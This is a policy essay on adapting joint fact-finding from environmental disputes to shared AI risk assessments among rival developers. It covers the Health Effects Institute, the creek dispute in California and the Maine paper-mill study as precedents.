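# Shared factual assessments of AI risk among competing developers

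## What joint fact-finding is and when it is expected to work

Frontier developers, the companies building the most capable AI models, disagree with one another, with governments and with outside critics about what those models can do and how much harm they could cause. Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much danger the benefits justify and who should bear it, but much of it is about facts. For example, a developer may conclude from its own tests that a model is safe to release, while a critic concludes the opposite from another test, or from repeating the same one with better tools and more attempts. Neither can easily check the other, because the developer holds most of the evidence, including the unreleased models, the full test results and the records of how customers use the product. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 large AI companies on openness in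 2024, and most did poorly on telling the public how they reduce risk. Outsiders who break a released model's safeguards to study them usually violate the terms of service and risk a ban or a lawsuit.

Mediators developed joint fact-finding to handle factual disputes in conflicts over rivers, water supplies and factory emissions. The parties together frame the factual questions, choose the experts and methods, and interpret the results. If it works, they produce a shared factual assessment, which is a statement of evidence and uncertainty that opponents accept as a basis for argument, even if they still disagree about what to do.

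### Adversarial science

Joint fact-finding is a response to adversarial science, the usual pattern in disputes, where each side hires its own experts and attacks the other side's studies. *Recasting Science* (Ozawa, 1991) gives the fight over leaded petrol as a typical case. In 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to reduce the lead additives in petrol. The Ethyl Corporation, which made them, contested every factual claim in the agency's argument: how much the health hazard would fall, which people were susceptible, how much of the lead in their blood came from other sources, and what level was acceptable. The record of the lawsuit ran past 10,000 pages, and the court remarked that one could pick out evidence that "supports virtually any inference one might care to draw".

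Ozawa blames the forum more than the participants. In a public hearing or written comment, information goes only from a party to the deciding official, and the party's aim is to persuade. No party gains by submitting a study that weakens its own case, so findings that might have brought two positions closer stay out of the record. The official receives analyses that use different units and address different points, and has to reconcile them alone.

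Officials often respond by calling in a further expert to break the tie. That helps if one side has made a mistake which a careful reviewer can find, but often neither has. Ozawa takes the example of a dispute between the state of Michigan and three Native American tribes over fishing in the Great Lakes, in which the state believed that tribal fishers under-reported their catch. A judge who had to divide the fish would have needed to pick one side's figures or split the difference, with no scientific ground for either. (The actual judge told the parties to negotiate, and they settled.)

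Ozawa and Susskind (1985), in *Mediating science-intensive policy disputes*, argued that such disputes mix a conflict over the science with a conflict over who gains and who loses. Technical argument can hide the second conflict, and a bargain that ignores the science can be dangerous. They thought the adversarial procedures of agencies and courts did badly at explaining evidence or resolving scientific differences, and they proposed mediation instead.

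*A Dialogue, Not a Diatribe* (Karl, Susskind and Wallace, 2007) sets out a full procedure for joint fact-finding. Its central premise is that people who have a say in designing, analysing and applying a study are more likely to value and use it. That premise is about acceptance, and a group could in principle accept false findings. Ozawa addresses this risk by arguing that scientists in a joint process answer more to their colleagues at the table than to a client, and can change their minds without letting anyone down. A scientist who thinks the group is wrong can also say so publicly, which would damage the agreement, so the others have a reason to listen.

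### How the process runs

Karl and colleagues divide joint fact-finding into six steps and *A User's Guide to Effective Joint Fact Finding* (Adler, 2014) divides it into eight, but the sequence is nearly the same. *Joint Fact-Finding in Practice* (Schenk, Vogel and colleagues, 2016) describes a Dutch project in which the city of Rotterdam and the national infrastructure ministry set out to learn how a severe flood would affect the roads, the electricity network and the gas and wastewater pipes in a district of about 15 square kilometres.

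First, a neutral outsider assesses the conflict by interviewing the parties, finding out what each wants and which facts they dispute, and judging whether joint research would help. A convener with no stake in the result then brings the parties together and runs the process. In environmental practice, a government agency and a professional mediator often share this role, with the agency calling the parties in and the mediator running the meetings. The group adopts a charter that covers conflicts of interest, the timetable and the rule for reaching agreement. Karl and colleagues ask for the support of an overwhelming majority, rather than unanimity, once everyone has had a hearing.

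Next, the parties turn their dispute into questions that research can answer. People who have argued for years may discover that they were arguing about different things. Karl and colleagues describe a dispute in Maine over cancer near a paper mill, in which some participants wanted to know whether the local cancer rate was unusual and others wanted to know what caused the cancer. The participants agreed to study the rate. The Rotterdam group asked whether the motorway could be used for evacuation, which networks mattered most before, during and after a flood, and in what order they would fail. It limited the study to one hypothetical flood and the state of the district five days later.

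The parties also choose the experts, usually by nomination and with a right to object. One side may pay for an expert under suitable terms. In a flood-control dispute in San José, California, the project's sponsors paid for an environmental consultant who answered to the whole group. Before they have any data, the parties also agree on the methods and consider what they will do if results conflict.

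The researchers explain their choices of method as they make them, rather than only presenting a finished study, and then help the parties interpret the results. Karl and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis at this stage, which means changing an assumption and seeing whether the conclusion changes. If it doesn't, the parties can stop arguing about that assumption. In Rotterdam the first results raised new questions, such as how long repairs to a flooded substation would take and who could order a preventive shutdown, and the researchers answered those before a third and final workshop. The group concluded that each network was fairly robust on its own and that the danger was one failure setting off another.

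The group then writes down what it knows and what it does not. The mediator usually drafts a single text, which can give a range of readings where the parties cannot agree on the wording. Adler counts it as a proper result if the parties narrow their disagreements or agree on a list of missing research.

In the last step, the findings go to the decision-makers. Karl and colleagues want the convener to promise in advance to accept the group's written statement and to answer for any departure from it. The Rotterdam project fell short on this step. Time and money ran out before the participants could work through the policy implications, most participants were technicians and advisers without the power to decide, and some wished they had a full written report. The manager of the energy network and the city's own asset manager did use the results. But most of the participants were professionals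 in related fields who shared a problem and had no history of conflict, so their success shows that the mechanics can work among willing participants but is little evidence of how they would work among opponents.

### What practitioners think it needs

Karl and colleagues name three conditions for a minimally acceptable process. First, all the key groups help frame the inquiry and choose their own representatives and the researchers. Second, the participants select a neutral facilitator. Third, the convener accepts a written statement from the parties and remains accountable for what happens to it. Adler's list is longer and more political. He wants a sponsor with a defined link to the formal decision, specific factual questions, and enough money. He also wants the process to take place when a policy choice is open and a reasonable deadline is near.

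Practitioners differ somewhat on who should convene the process. Adler insists that conveners stay neutral and not use the process to secure an outcome they already prefer. *Joint Fact Finding*, a Swiss method guide from sciencesnaturelles.ch, says the parties should regard the convener as the legitimate decision-maker. Decision-makers usually have preferences, so it is hard for one convener to meet both requirements, which is a good reason to have someone else run the meetings.

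The choice of experts causes as much trouble. *Joint Fact-Finding Builds Consensus, Makes Partners Out of Adversaries*, by the American mediation organisation RESOLVE, recounts a visit by Masahiro Matsuura of the University of Tokyo, who described how the Fukushima nuclear disaster damaged public trust in Japanese institutions. This made it harder to find experts whom all the important parties would believe. The same loss of trust was the reason to try joint fact-finding, so such experts are hardest to find where people most need the method. Scott McCreary, a Californian mediator, has dealt with the problem by negotiating early. In a dispute over farm water, his firm, CONCUR, first sought agreement from the leading parties on the criteria for recruiting a panel of scientists, and on a date and format that would let the state and federal water programme use the panel's report. Even so, CONCUR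 concedes in *New JFF Course at ACR EPP Conference June 12 2018* (2018) that after thirty years the techniques remain "easier said than done".

Neither Karl and colleagues nor Adler give a separate place in their lists to control of the data or to the right to publish, probably because anyone can take a sample from a river. Nobody can take a sample from an unreleased AI model without the developer's consent. With those two matters added, the practitioners' conditions come down to five questions:

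1. Who frames the questions? A party that sets them alone can choose the ones with comfortable answers.
2. Who picks the experts? Every side needs a say and a right to object, and the experts must answer to the whole group, whoever pays them.
3. Who holds the data? A party that controls access can practise selective disclosure, which means releasing true results that favour its case and withholding the rest.
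4. Who may publish? Experts need to be able to report an unwelcome finding, and dissenters to record their dissent, without asking one party's permission.
5. What decision follows? Someone with authority should commit beforehand to a use for the findings and a date.

### Objections

Many disputes that look factual are mainly about something else, such as money or respect. When New York City planned a waste incinerator at the Brooklyn Navy Yard, two teams of researchers produced estimates of the health risk that differed 240-fold. A day-long meeting of experts and parties to the dispute showed that the teams had made different judgements where knowledge was lacking, and that the higher estimate reflected a greater reluctance to impose risk on people. Ozawa doubts that closing the gap between the estimates would have ended the dispute. The neighbours in Williamsburg were also concerned about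 their property values and felt that the city did not respect them.

Supporters of joint fact-finding accept that it may not produce agreement. The MIT Science Impact Collaborative's *Joint Fact-Finding* promises only a common understanding of the situation, since parties with different values will read the same data differently. Ozawa adds that once the parties see both estimates as scientifically defensible, nobody can pretend that science has settled the matter, and they have to argue about risk openly. That seems right, but it is less than the phrase "resolving a dispute" suggests. The Michigan fishing case shows that some disputes can even end without any factual agreement, since the parties divided the catch while each kept its own view of the fish population.

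Unequal power is a harder problem to solve. Ozawa notes that large petrochemical manufacturers have proprietary data on the substances they use and health records of exposed workers, and that regulators have nothing comparable. A poorer group may endorse a conclusion that it had no means of checking. Officials can also win over a citizens' committee through hospitality and long acquaintance, until its members share the sponsor's outlook.

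Proponents reply that adversarial science treats poorer groups worse. In joint fact-finding, these groups gain access to data and expertise they could not buy, and they can pool what they have. *Reflections from Practice Series 3*, from CAO, the ombudsman for the World Bank Group's private-sector arms, recommends the method for conflicts between companies and neighbouring communities, where the communities may distrust both the environmental study and the people who carried it out. The benefits to the richer party are less obvious. Ozawa argues that it gains credibility, because officials discount corporate science as self-serving, and predictability, because fewer people go to court over a decision they helped to make. She admits that it also gives up its advantage in information and its freedom to exploit uncertainty. Since the process is voluntary, the party with the data can decline to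 take part whenever it values those advantages more than credibility.

Joint research also takes time, which may suit parties who benefit from the status quo. Karl and colleagues point out that parties in adversarial disputes already use gaps in knowledge to delay decisions. Joint research can be fairly quick, however. According to Ozawa, an agency like the EPA may spend three to five years developing a set of rules, while the group that negotiated its rule on wood-burning stoves met over six months. The Californian water panel deliberated for two and a half days. But each of those groups worked to a deadline. Without one, parties can easily use a call for joint study to postpone regulation while appearing constructive, so they would do well to agree at the start on what happens if the study is late.

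The evidence that joint fact-finding works comes largely from professional practitioners. Susskind helped to found the Consensus Building Institute, whose mediators ran the Maine process. Karl and colleagues count that process among their three successes, although it never established whether the towns had a cancer cluster. Their account of the Californian water panel draws on a case study co-written by McCreary, whose firm ran the panel. Adler lists eight projects and no failures. Schenk and colleagues are more critical and found relatively few examples in practice, but one of these researchers had helped to design and carry out the Rotterdam project that they assess.

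Some empirical research covers broader processes than joint fact-finding. Emerson, Orr and colleagues trace the study of environmental mediation back to work by Gail Bingham in 1986. *Learning in participatory environmental governance* (Newig, Jager and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of case studies on public participation in general. No study has compared disputes that used joint fact-finding with similar disputes that did not. Ozawa comes closest, but the adversarial side of her comparison consists of hypothetical scenarios. The five questions above therefore rest on the informed judgement of experienced people, not on a tested theory.

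### Capability evaluations and risk assessments

People arguing about whether an AI model is dangerous often confuse two kinds of finding, capability evaluations and risk assessments. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous things such as helping with cyberattacks. A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely and how severe harm is, and it requires both test results and assumptions about users, safeguards and the world.

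Suppose a developer and a critic both accept that a model broke into 30 of 50 test networks. They can still disagree about nearly everything that matters for policy. They may differ on whether real networks are better defended than the test ones, and whether the model's safeguards will stop a criminal who has a month to get around them. They may also differ on how much the model adds to what the same criminal could already do with ordinary tools, and how fast defenders, who can use the model too, will repair the weaknesses it finds. Small differences on each point can multiply into a very large difference in their estimates of the risk. The New York estimates show how far apart competent people's conclusions can be for this reason.

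Ozawa observes that the same increase in cancer risk can look negligible when stated as one person's lifetime risk and alarming when stated as the number of cancers across a population. Developers and critics can likewise choose either presentation when they describe the chance of a rare disaster from a product with many users.

Capability evaluations involve judgement as well. The score depends on which tools the testers gave the model, how many attempts they allowed and how hard they worked to draw out its best performance. A failed attempt shows only that these testers, with this set-up, did not get the model to do the task. Joint fact-finding still fits this part of the problem best, because opponents can agree on a set-up in advance and observe the result, much as they can agree on where to place an air monitor.

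A more modest aim is realistic for risk assessments. The parties could list the assumptions behind their estimates, record who holds each one, and use sensitivity analysis to find the few that account for most of the difference between the estimates. They would probably not converge on a number, but they would know which further evidence could bring them closer. A government that followed one side would know which assumption it was relying on. Distinguishing test results from risk assessments also helps prevent two common mistakes: developers presenting a low test score as proof that a product is safe, and critics presenting a high one as proof that catastrophe is near.

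### Private evidence, rival firms and findings that age

Three features of AI make joint fact-finding harder than in the environmental disputes where the method developed. The first is that the evidence is private. In the older disputes, a party that distrusted the others could often collect its own data, at least in principle. The developer of an unreleased model decides who sees it, for how long and with which safeguards switched off, and so controls what outsiders can find. One response, from autumn 2026, is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee.

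Commercial competition is another obstacle. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and each has secrets that a thorough joint study might expose. A finding that one company's model is unusually dangerous helps its rivals, so every participant has a reason to care whose model the group tests first. An agreement among competitors on what to do about a shared danger may also raise antitrust questions. Competitors can still cooperate, as American carmakers have done by funding a research body, the Health Effects Institute, jointly with their regulator for decades. But one group may not be able to speak for a whole industry. In the wood stove negotiations, Ozawa reports, the small manufacturers insisted on their own representatives because they thought the largest producers dominated the trade association. Small AI developers, and those that publish their models for anyone to download,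 could make the same objection to a group made up of the leading companies.

Findings about AI also go out of date quickly. The San José group formed in June 1997 and its members ratified their agreement in July 1998, and the river changed little in those thirteen months. A frontier developer may replace its best model two or three times in that period, and may change the safeguards on an existing model in an afternoon. A joint report on last year's model would be mostly of historical interest by the time the parties had agreed on its wording. Karl and colleagues tie joint fact-finding in environmental cases to continued monitoring and revision because nature is uncertain, and the case for doing so is stronger for AI. The parties would have to agree once on the questions, the access and the rules for publication, then let the experts repeat the tests on each new model. They would also have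 to fix a date for reopening the agreement, when the tests have become too easy.

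## Environmental disputes in which opponents commissioned the science together

The New York Bight, the stretch of the Atlantic between Long Island and southern New Jersey, receives sewage and runoff from a very crowded coast. In the 1980s, scientists, government agencies and interest groups negotiated over pollution there in the New York Bight Initiative. *Resolving science-intensive public policy disputes* (McCreary, 1989) draws lessons from the initiative for other conflicts that depend on science.

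The work is a doctoral thesis by a member of the small group that was developing the method. Susskind supervised it, and McCreary was an associate of the MIT-Harvard Public Disputes Program from 1984 to 1988, according to McCreary's curriculum vitae (2016). An insider can be a good guide to how such a negotiation runs, but people with less invested in the answer are better placed to judge whether it settled anything.

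### Drafting from a single text

In single-text negotiation, a mediator listens to the parties and writes a first draft that belongs to none of them. In an ordinary negotiation each side brings its own draft, and every change looks like a concession. With a single text, the parties only say what is wrong with the draft and why, without having to accept it or offer a rival version. The mediator keeps revising the draft and bringing it back until further changes would lose as much support as they gain. The parties accept or reject the whole text only at that point. American diplomats used the technique at Camp David in 1978, when they took Egypt and Israel through more than twenty drafts in thirteen days.

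Suppose a draft on coastal pollution states that a city's sewage is the main source of a contaminant in fish. The city's engineers object that all the samples came from one wet spring, and a fishing group objects that the draft leaves out the river. The mediator could rewrite the sentence to give sewage's share as a range and say which season the samples came from, and could add winter and river samples to a list of missing research. Both parties would have improved the finding without having to back down in public.

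The technique works better for treaties than for factual findings. Two governments can accept an ambiguous clause, and sometimes they sign only because it is ambiguous, but an official deciding whether to close a fishery cannot use an ambiguous finding. The mediator also has a lot of influence over the wording, and a tired group may accept a smooth sentence that hides a real disagreement. In factual work, it is better to state the disagreement precisely in the text and name those on each side.

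Official planning for the Bight continued after the initiative. Callahan (1999) told a US House committee that the EPA had brought the New York-New Jersey Harbor into its National Estuary Program in 1988, after growing public concern about the harbour and the Bight. Agencies, scientists, businesses and environmentalists took part in the resulting New York-New Jersey Harbor Estuary Program. Its *New York Bight Restoration Plan* (1993), a report to Congress, covered floating debris, pathogens, toxic contamination, excess nutrients and lost habitat. The programme had its own mandate from Congress, so the plan is not evidence that the earlier negotiation succeeded.

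### Forty years of rival studies on San Francisquito Creek

*San Francisquito Creek* (Rofougaran and Karl, 2005) examines a Californian dispute in which a federal agency offered the parties joint fact-finding, but they never adopted it. The paper shows in detail what opponents did with science they commissioned separately, but it cannot show that joint fact-finding fails.

The creek runs 14 miles from a dam on Stanford University's land to San Francisco Bay. It forms the boundary between two counties and passes through parts of five towns. Some of the towns are very rich, and one, East Palo Alto, is poor. In December 1955 the creek flooded about 700 homes. After that, the factual questions were how much water a large storm would send down the creek and what would contain it.

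The US Army Corps of Engineers made the first proposal in 1961, recommending a 97-foot dam on Stanford land. Stanford objected that the dam would threaten its biological preserve and occupy a site it wanted for a particle accelerator, and by 1962 the proposal had failed. The Corps then announced that it would not consider another plan until local opinion was united. Opponents produced several studies to refute the Corps. The most thorough was a 1968 dissertation by James Vincent, an engineering student at Stanford, who estimated much smaller flood flows than the Corps had and recommended enlarging the channel downstream and keeping it clear of debris.

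After long and heated discussion, the local agencies and the Corps accepted Vincent's report, and work on the banks followed in 1972. So the losing side accepted science from the university whose land the dam would have flooded. That same year the Corps released a study suggesting that another proposal, a diversion channel, would not work, and the cities dropped the proposal. Rofougaran and Karl conclude that the parties have not used research to resolve the dispute. That is true of the dispute as a whole, but their chronology includes these two cases in which a study changed what people built.

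After Vincent's estimate was accepted, the creek overflowed again in February 1998, flooding 1,700 homes and causing about $28 million in damage. This doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because maintenance had been poor for years. The two counties had agreed in 1958 to maintain the levees but never defined "maintenance", and East Palo Alto, which became a city only in 1983, was not bound by the agreement and could not afford the work.

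### An offer that the flood authority did not take up

The 1998 flood led the local governments to create the San Francisquito Creek Joint Powers Authority (SFCJPA) in May 1999. Its five voting members were the cities of Palo Alto, Menlo Park and East Palo Alto and the two counties' water and flood-control districts. Stanford joined without a vote. The authority considered four options:

- build nothing, and leave owners in the flood zone to buy insurance
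- widen the natural channel, which meant buying dozens of expensive properties
- hold back floodwater in a basin upstream, at the cost of streamside habitat and the passage of fish
- carry the water through an underground concrete conduit, which would protect against major floods but displace several hundred families

It commissioned study after study on these options and, according to Rofougaran and Karl, could make little use of them in its decisions.

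Meanwhile the US Geological Survey (USGS) was looking for a place to test joint fact-finding. Karl had developed the agency's project for this purpose, and a local mediator suggested the creek. A volunteer group, later called the Watershed Council, agreed to take part. Representatives of 40 agencies, community groups and landowners had founded it in 1993. Four citizens and one scientist formed a steering committee, and the work ran from autumn 2000 to 2004. A group of council members and USGS scientists decided that the watershed needed a sediment budget, an account of how much sediment enters, settles and leaves. The old reservoir behind Stanford's dam was filling up, and nobody knew what would happen to flooding and fish downstream once it was full.

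This was citizen participation in research, and it was apparently friendly. It was not joint fact-finding among opponents, because the San Francisquito Creek Joint Powers Authority, which had to decide about floods, did not take part. The USGS and the authority occasionally exchanged messages about the method, but nothing came of them. In 2004, the year the USGS project ended, two consulting firms delivered the authority's own sediment study, the *San Francisquito Creek Watershed Analysis and Sediment Reduction Plan*.

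### Why officials and residents distrusted the studies

Rofougaran and Karl interviewed most of the scientists, officials and activists involved, in two rounds. They found that the authority's board would commission research on a single issue and then have little or no contact with the researchers for months. The technical staff of the local agencies then condensed and reinterpreted the results in a summary for the board. Only the engineers on those staffs were fairly satisfied with the arrangement, while scientists and decision-makers were highly dissatisfied.

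One decision-maker complained that local scientists changed their minds and contradicted one another, and said, "I don't know what to believe any more." Another alleged, off the record, that board members had pushed for a study to delay a decision that would have endangered a profitable housing project. The allegation is unconfirmed, but an official who suspects this of one study will read the next one more skeptically, however good it is.

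Many scientists did not want to take part, citing lack of time and chaotic public meetings. Mary Lou Zoback of the USGS spoke of a "negative reward" for academics who work in public life, because colleagues wonder how someone who has to compromise can be a good scientist. This is an obstacle to any joint process, since the experts whom all sides respect may have the most to lose by joining.

The interviews are limited evidence. Rofougaran and Karl report one common answer for each group, so a reader can't tell how many people disagreed. They also drew the citizens from the most active volunteers in the USGS project, who were more likely than their neighbours to favour taking part in research.

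Philippe Cohen, the director of Stanford's preserve, commissioned his own study of the sediment entering the reservoir. The consultants found very large amounts, apparently from natural erosion. When Cohen presented the analysis to residents, they rejected all of it, and he called the meeting an "Alice-in-Wonderland experience". Rofougaran and Karl reply that he should have consulted the residents on the study's design. They add that if residents had taken part throughout, the conclusions would "most probably be different".

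That last claim should worry supporters of the method. Participation could properly change the conclusions by adding observations that outsiders lacked, or by changing the question, for example if the residents cared about a particular road or a nineteenth-century logging site that the consultants had ignored. But if the residents' presence changed the answer even though the question and measurements stayed the same, the process gained acceptance by sacrificing accuracy. Rofougaran and Karl do not say which kind of change they mean. Agreeing on the methods before anyone has data is the main protection against the second kind, because it leaves the parties less room to adjust the answer afterwards.

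### Was the missing process the cause?

Rofougaran and Karl identify the lack of an effective collaborative process as a major reason for the deadlock. They are not neutral on this point, because Karl had built the project that was promoting joint fact-finding, and their paper came out of its partnership with the mediators of the Consensus Building Institute. They do call the method a hypothesis to test, but the dispute over the creek could not test it because nobody there tried it.

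Their history also supports a more ordinary explanation, which is that flood works were expensive and the governments could not agree on how to divide the bill. State law required a flood-control district to cover a whole watershed, but the creek was a county boundary. San Mateo County's 1969 construction rule applied to only one bank. No study, even a joint one, can determine how much of its neighbour's flood protection a city ought to pay for. A joint study might have narrowed the options and perhaps made an agreement over costs easier to reach, but dividing those costs would still have been a political decision.

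The flood-control group in San José, in the same county as Palo Alto, ratified its agreement five months after San Francisquito Creek flooded. The San José group was arguing about a specific project that its sponsors wanted to build, while the governments along the creek had four options and no agreed way to pay for any of them. That difference may have mattered more than the quality of the meetings, though one pair of cases is weak evidence.

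### An inconclusive joint study in Maine

In the Maine paper-mill dispute, the parties agreed on a study through a group called the Northern Oxford County Coalition. They had been arguing over the numbers for years. *Her town depended on the mill*, from CHEJ, a campaign group on toxic pollution, describes how a doctor in the mill town of Rumford read a study in 1981 suggesting that local rates of prostate and colon cancer were nearly double the national average. The hospital's directors ignored it. A few years later a state health survey pointed to high rates of cancer and lung disease, but the state epidemiologist called the data inconclusive. In 1991 a television series named the area "Cancer Valley".

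The coalition's study of the cancer rate was inconclusive. Rofougaran and Karl predict that people who help produce an inconclusive study will understand why it is inconclusive and so will accept it. Maine is a fair test of that prediction, and the evidence is mixed. Karl and colleagues count the process as a success. Residents who contributed to The Architectural League's *River Valley, Maine* write that studies found nothing conclusive to connect the mill's pollution with disease, and that "citizen fact-finding ended in frustration". They do not name the coalition, so their complaint may also cover other efforts. They then collected the stories of people with cancer into a yearbook, hoping that enough faces would make the facts hard to ignore.

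Both accounts could be right. The participants may have learned to trust one another and understand the limits of the data, while neighbours who never attended a meeting saw another study that failed to explain why people were ill. Representatives can share what they learned only if they report back often. The choice of question matters too. The rate was easier to study, but many residents wanted to know about the mill. Even a clear answer on the rate would have left that dispute open.

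### Timing, authority and control of data

Practitioners give advice about timing that is hard to follow together. Mostashari, in *Building the Role of Science in Environmental Policy Processes*, recommends starting before a dispute becomes too polarised, while Adler recommends waiting until a decision is near. Early on, few people see a need to attend, and by the time a decision approaches, people have often chosen sides. When San Mateo County drafted limits on building near the creek in 1999, property owners formed a protest movement before the rules were final.

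The creek's history favours staying close to a decision. The two studies that changed events there, Vincent's and the Corps's study of the diversion channel, both assessed works that someone was proposing to build. The USGS project had a longer and more scientific agenda, and the flood authority had no date by which it needed the results. (The two successful studies also spared people a large construction project, which probably made them easier to accept.)

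The Watershed Council had broad membership and useful studies but no power, and officials who praised its reports did not know what to do with them. The flood authority had formal standing, but its members continued to act separately. Rofougaran and Karl want the convener to promise in writing to carry out whatever the group decides. Few elected boards would sign that in advance, and some could not do so lawfully. Two years later, Karl and colleagues asked for a milder promise, that the convener answer for any departure from the group's decision. This is more realistic, and it would also have given the creek's residents a definite commitment to hold the flood authority to.

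Rofougaran and Karl do not describe any party at the creek hiding data, and both Stanford and the USGS had more information than anyone used. The people who chose the question for each study held the power, along with the staff who summarised the answer for the board. Open data would not have fixed either problem. The comprehensive plan that SFCJPA (2026) circulated for a June meeting includes a creek monitoring system and readings from a USGS gauge on Stanford's golf course, so the old opponents can now look at the same water measurements. The plan also maps the floodplain and gives an approximate count of the parcels still "to be addressed".

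## A research institute funded jointly by carmakers and their regulator

Since 1980, American vehicle makers and the EPA have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit corporation in Boston that studies how air pollution affects health. HEI is a permanent arrangement, unlike the joint studies in San José and Maine, which each grew out of a single dispute. It is the closest precedent for an assessor that rival AI developers would share with a government.

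HEI differs from joint fact-finding in that the opposing parties, who fund and advise it, leave the choice of studies and the interpretation of results to scientists who do not work for them.

### Money, board and committees

The founders of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) wanted impartial science that people on both sides would trust when making decisions about vehicle emissions, according to HEI's *Energy Research Program* (2025). The EPA normally supplies half of the core budget and the vehicle industry the other half. The EPA's share for 2015 to 2020 was $25 million, according to its *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2018). *HEI Sponsors* lists 24 vehicle and engine makers, including Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen, but not their contributions. If they all paid the same, each would supply about 2% of the core budget, so one company could leave in protest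 without doing much damage. The EPA's departure would remove half the money.

An independent board of directors governs the institute. Its founding chair was Archibald Cox, according to Wikipedia's *Health Effects Institute*. Cox was the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered fired, so it was hard to accuse him of bending to pressure. HEI Energy, an affiliate that studies oil and gas production, promises in *Our mission* that no director has ties to a sponsor. Under such a rule, sponsors who chose the directors could still pick sympathetic people with no formal ties to them, so a similar body for AI would need to give each side a veto over appointments or let the board choose its own successors.

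Two committees of scientists do most of the institute's work. The Research Committee, which has ten members according to Participedia, defines and oversees the research programme. HEI Energy says that in its own version of the process, the committee publishes a question and invites applications, a special panel judges their scientific quality, and the committee recommends which to fund. The board then checks that the selection was fair and independent.

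A separate Review Committee assesses the finished work. People who chose the question and the researchers and spent the money tend to want the study to have been worthwhile, which makes them poor judges of its flaws. HEI publishes the reviewers' commentary together with the researchers' report.

HEI takes no position on policy. Its charter, as quoted in an EPA grant record, is to carry out and evaluate research and "provide the results to the public and interested governmental agencies". If the institute recommended a particular limit on exhaust, it would side with one sponsor and give the other a reason to stop paying. Because HEI takes no position, a carmaker can also accept a finding while opposing the rule the EPA bases on it.

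The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the arrangement after six years. In GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), officials from both the EPA and the industry called the research credible and objective. The EPA rated at least 44% of it as highly relevant to current policy, so a good deal may have been less relevant, and GAO suggested more open dialogue between the agency and the institute. Sponsors who steer the research more closely get more useful answers, but they make the institute less independent. The Health Effects Institute says it now consults the EPA, the industry and outside scientists when it writes its five-year plan.

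### The dispute over fine particles

The Health Effects Institute faced the hardest test of its design in the late 1990s, when it took on a dispute in which its two sponsors had opposing interests. Its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) gives a full account.

The Six Cities Study, published in 1993 by Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjustment for smoking, weight, education and other differences, death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In 1995 Arden Pope and colleagues published an analysis of 552,138 adults whom American Cancer Society volunteers had enrolled in 1982. Measurements of fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel, were available for 50 cities. Among these, the adjusted death rate was 17% higher in the most polluted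 city than in the least polluted.

The EPA relied partly on these results in 1997 when it set the first national standards for fine particles. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists challenged the results. Critics said that people in dirty cities might also have smoked more, exercised less or worked in dirtier jobs, and that the researchers had not fully allowed for these differences. They also said the pollution measurements covered too few years to represent a lifetime of exposure. Others thought a different statistical model might give a different answer.

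Nobody could test these objections without the individual records. Some critics argued that federally funded data should be public. The researchers replied that they had promised participants confidentiality, and they and their institutions also claimed intellectual property rights in the data. In January 1997 the EPA wrote to Dockery and Pope, urging them to find a way for other scientists to examine the basis of their work. That April, Harvard asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis and offered access to its data, and the Cancer Society soon did the same.

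### Access through a trusted third party

HEI's board appointed a panel of nine experts to supervise the reanalysis. The board excluded anyone who had worked on the two studies but allowed people with opinions about them, and two members, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of the evidence. Scientists from General Motors, Mobil, the EPA, the United Auto Workers and the American Lung Association sat on a separate advisory board and commented on the questions and the early results. About 75 people, including the original researchers and their critics, attended a workshop on what the reanalysis should examine.

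Thirteen research teams applied for the work. The panel considered their expertise and then their conflicts of interest, such as working closely with the original researchers, doing research meant to support one side of the dispute over the new standards, or helping to write the EPA's scientific review. It chose a group from Canadian universities led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

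In March 1998 all the participants signed a memorandum on the data. Its main terms were:

- The original researchers and their institutions kept ownership of the original data, and the reanalysts owned the new data they produced.
- The reanalysts worked in a dedicated, secure computing facility and had to return or dispose of every copy of the original data at the end.
- HEI could show the reanalysts' data to its reviewers under confidentiality agreements, but nobody else could see the original records without the original researchers' written consent.
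- The original researchers could publish comments on the results in the same volume.

HEI had also promised from the start to describe all the methods, analyses and results publicly, so the original researchers could respond to the findings but not block their release. They later wrote that they entered the project "with considerable trepidation" because they did not know who the analysts would be or how far the reanalysis would go.

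These arrangements took more than a year, from Harvard's request in April 1997 to the start of the reanalysis in July 1998. The reanalysis then took two years and cost $899,046. That was fast enough for air pollution, because the EPA planned its next decision on the standards for 2002. AI developers and their critics would need to sign an equivalent memorandum before a dispute began.

### What the auditors found

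An audit team drew random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates from each study and compared them with the computer files. If 5% of the records had been wrong, a sample of 250 would have had about a three-in-a-million chance of containing no errors.

The auditors found errors in both studies. A programming error in the Six Cities Study had cut short the follow-up of some participants, losing about 1% of the total observation time. The Cancer Society analysis had mistakenly left out 7,706 women who were former smokers and 5,421 deaths among women. When the reanalysts corrected these errors, the estimated risks generally rose slightly.

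Krewski's team could not audit some records. The Cancer Society had destroyed its paper questionnaires after microfilming them, and had lost other records when it moved from New York to Atlanta. None of the raw pollution measurements for its study survived, so the team built a new set from EPA databases. Using average particle levels for 63 cities, the team found an excess risk of death of 12% rather than 18%, still clearly above zero.

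The table compares the original estimates with those the team obtained by applying the same methods to the corrected data. Each figure is a relative risk, the death rate in the most polluted city divided by the rate in the least polluted, so 1.26 means a rate 26% higher. The 95% confidence interval, in brackets, is a range that allows for chance variation. If it includes 1, chance alone could explain the difference.

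| Study and cause of death | Original estimate | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Six Cities, all causes | 1.26 (1.08–1.47) | 1.28 (1.10–1.48) |
| Six Cities, heart and lung disease | 1.37 (1.11–1.68) | 1.38 (1.12–1.69) |
| Six Cities, lung cancer | 1.37 (0.81–2.31) | 1.43 (0.85–2.41) |
| Cancer Society, all causes | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) | 1.18 (1.10–1.27) |
| Cancer Society, heart and lung disease | 1.31 (1.17–1.46) | 1.32 (1.19–1.46) |
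| Cancer Society, lung cancer | 1.03 (0.80–1.33) | 1.02 (0.80–1.30) |

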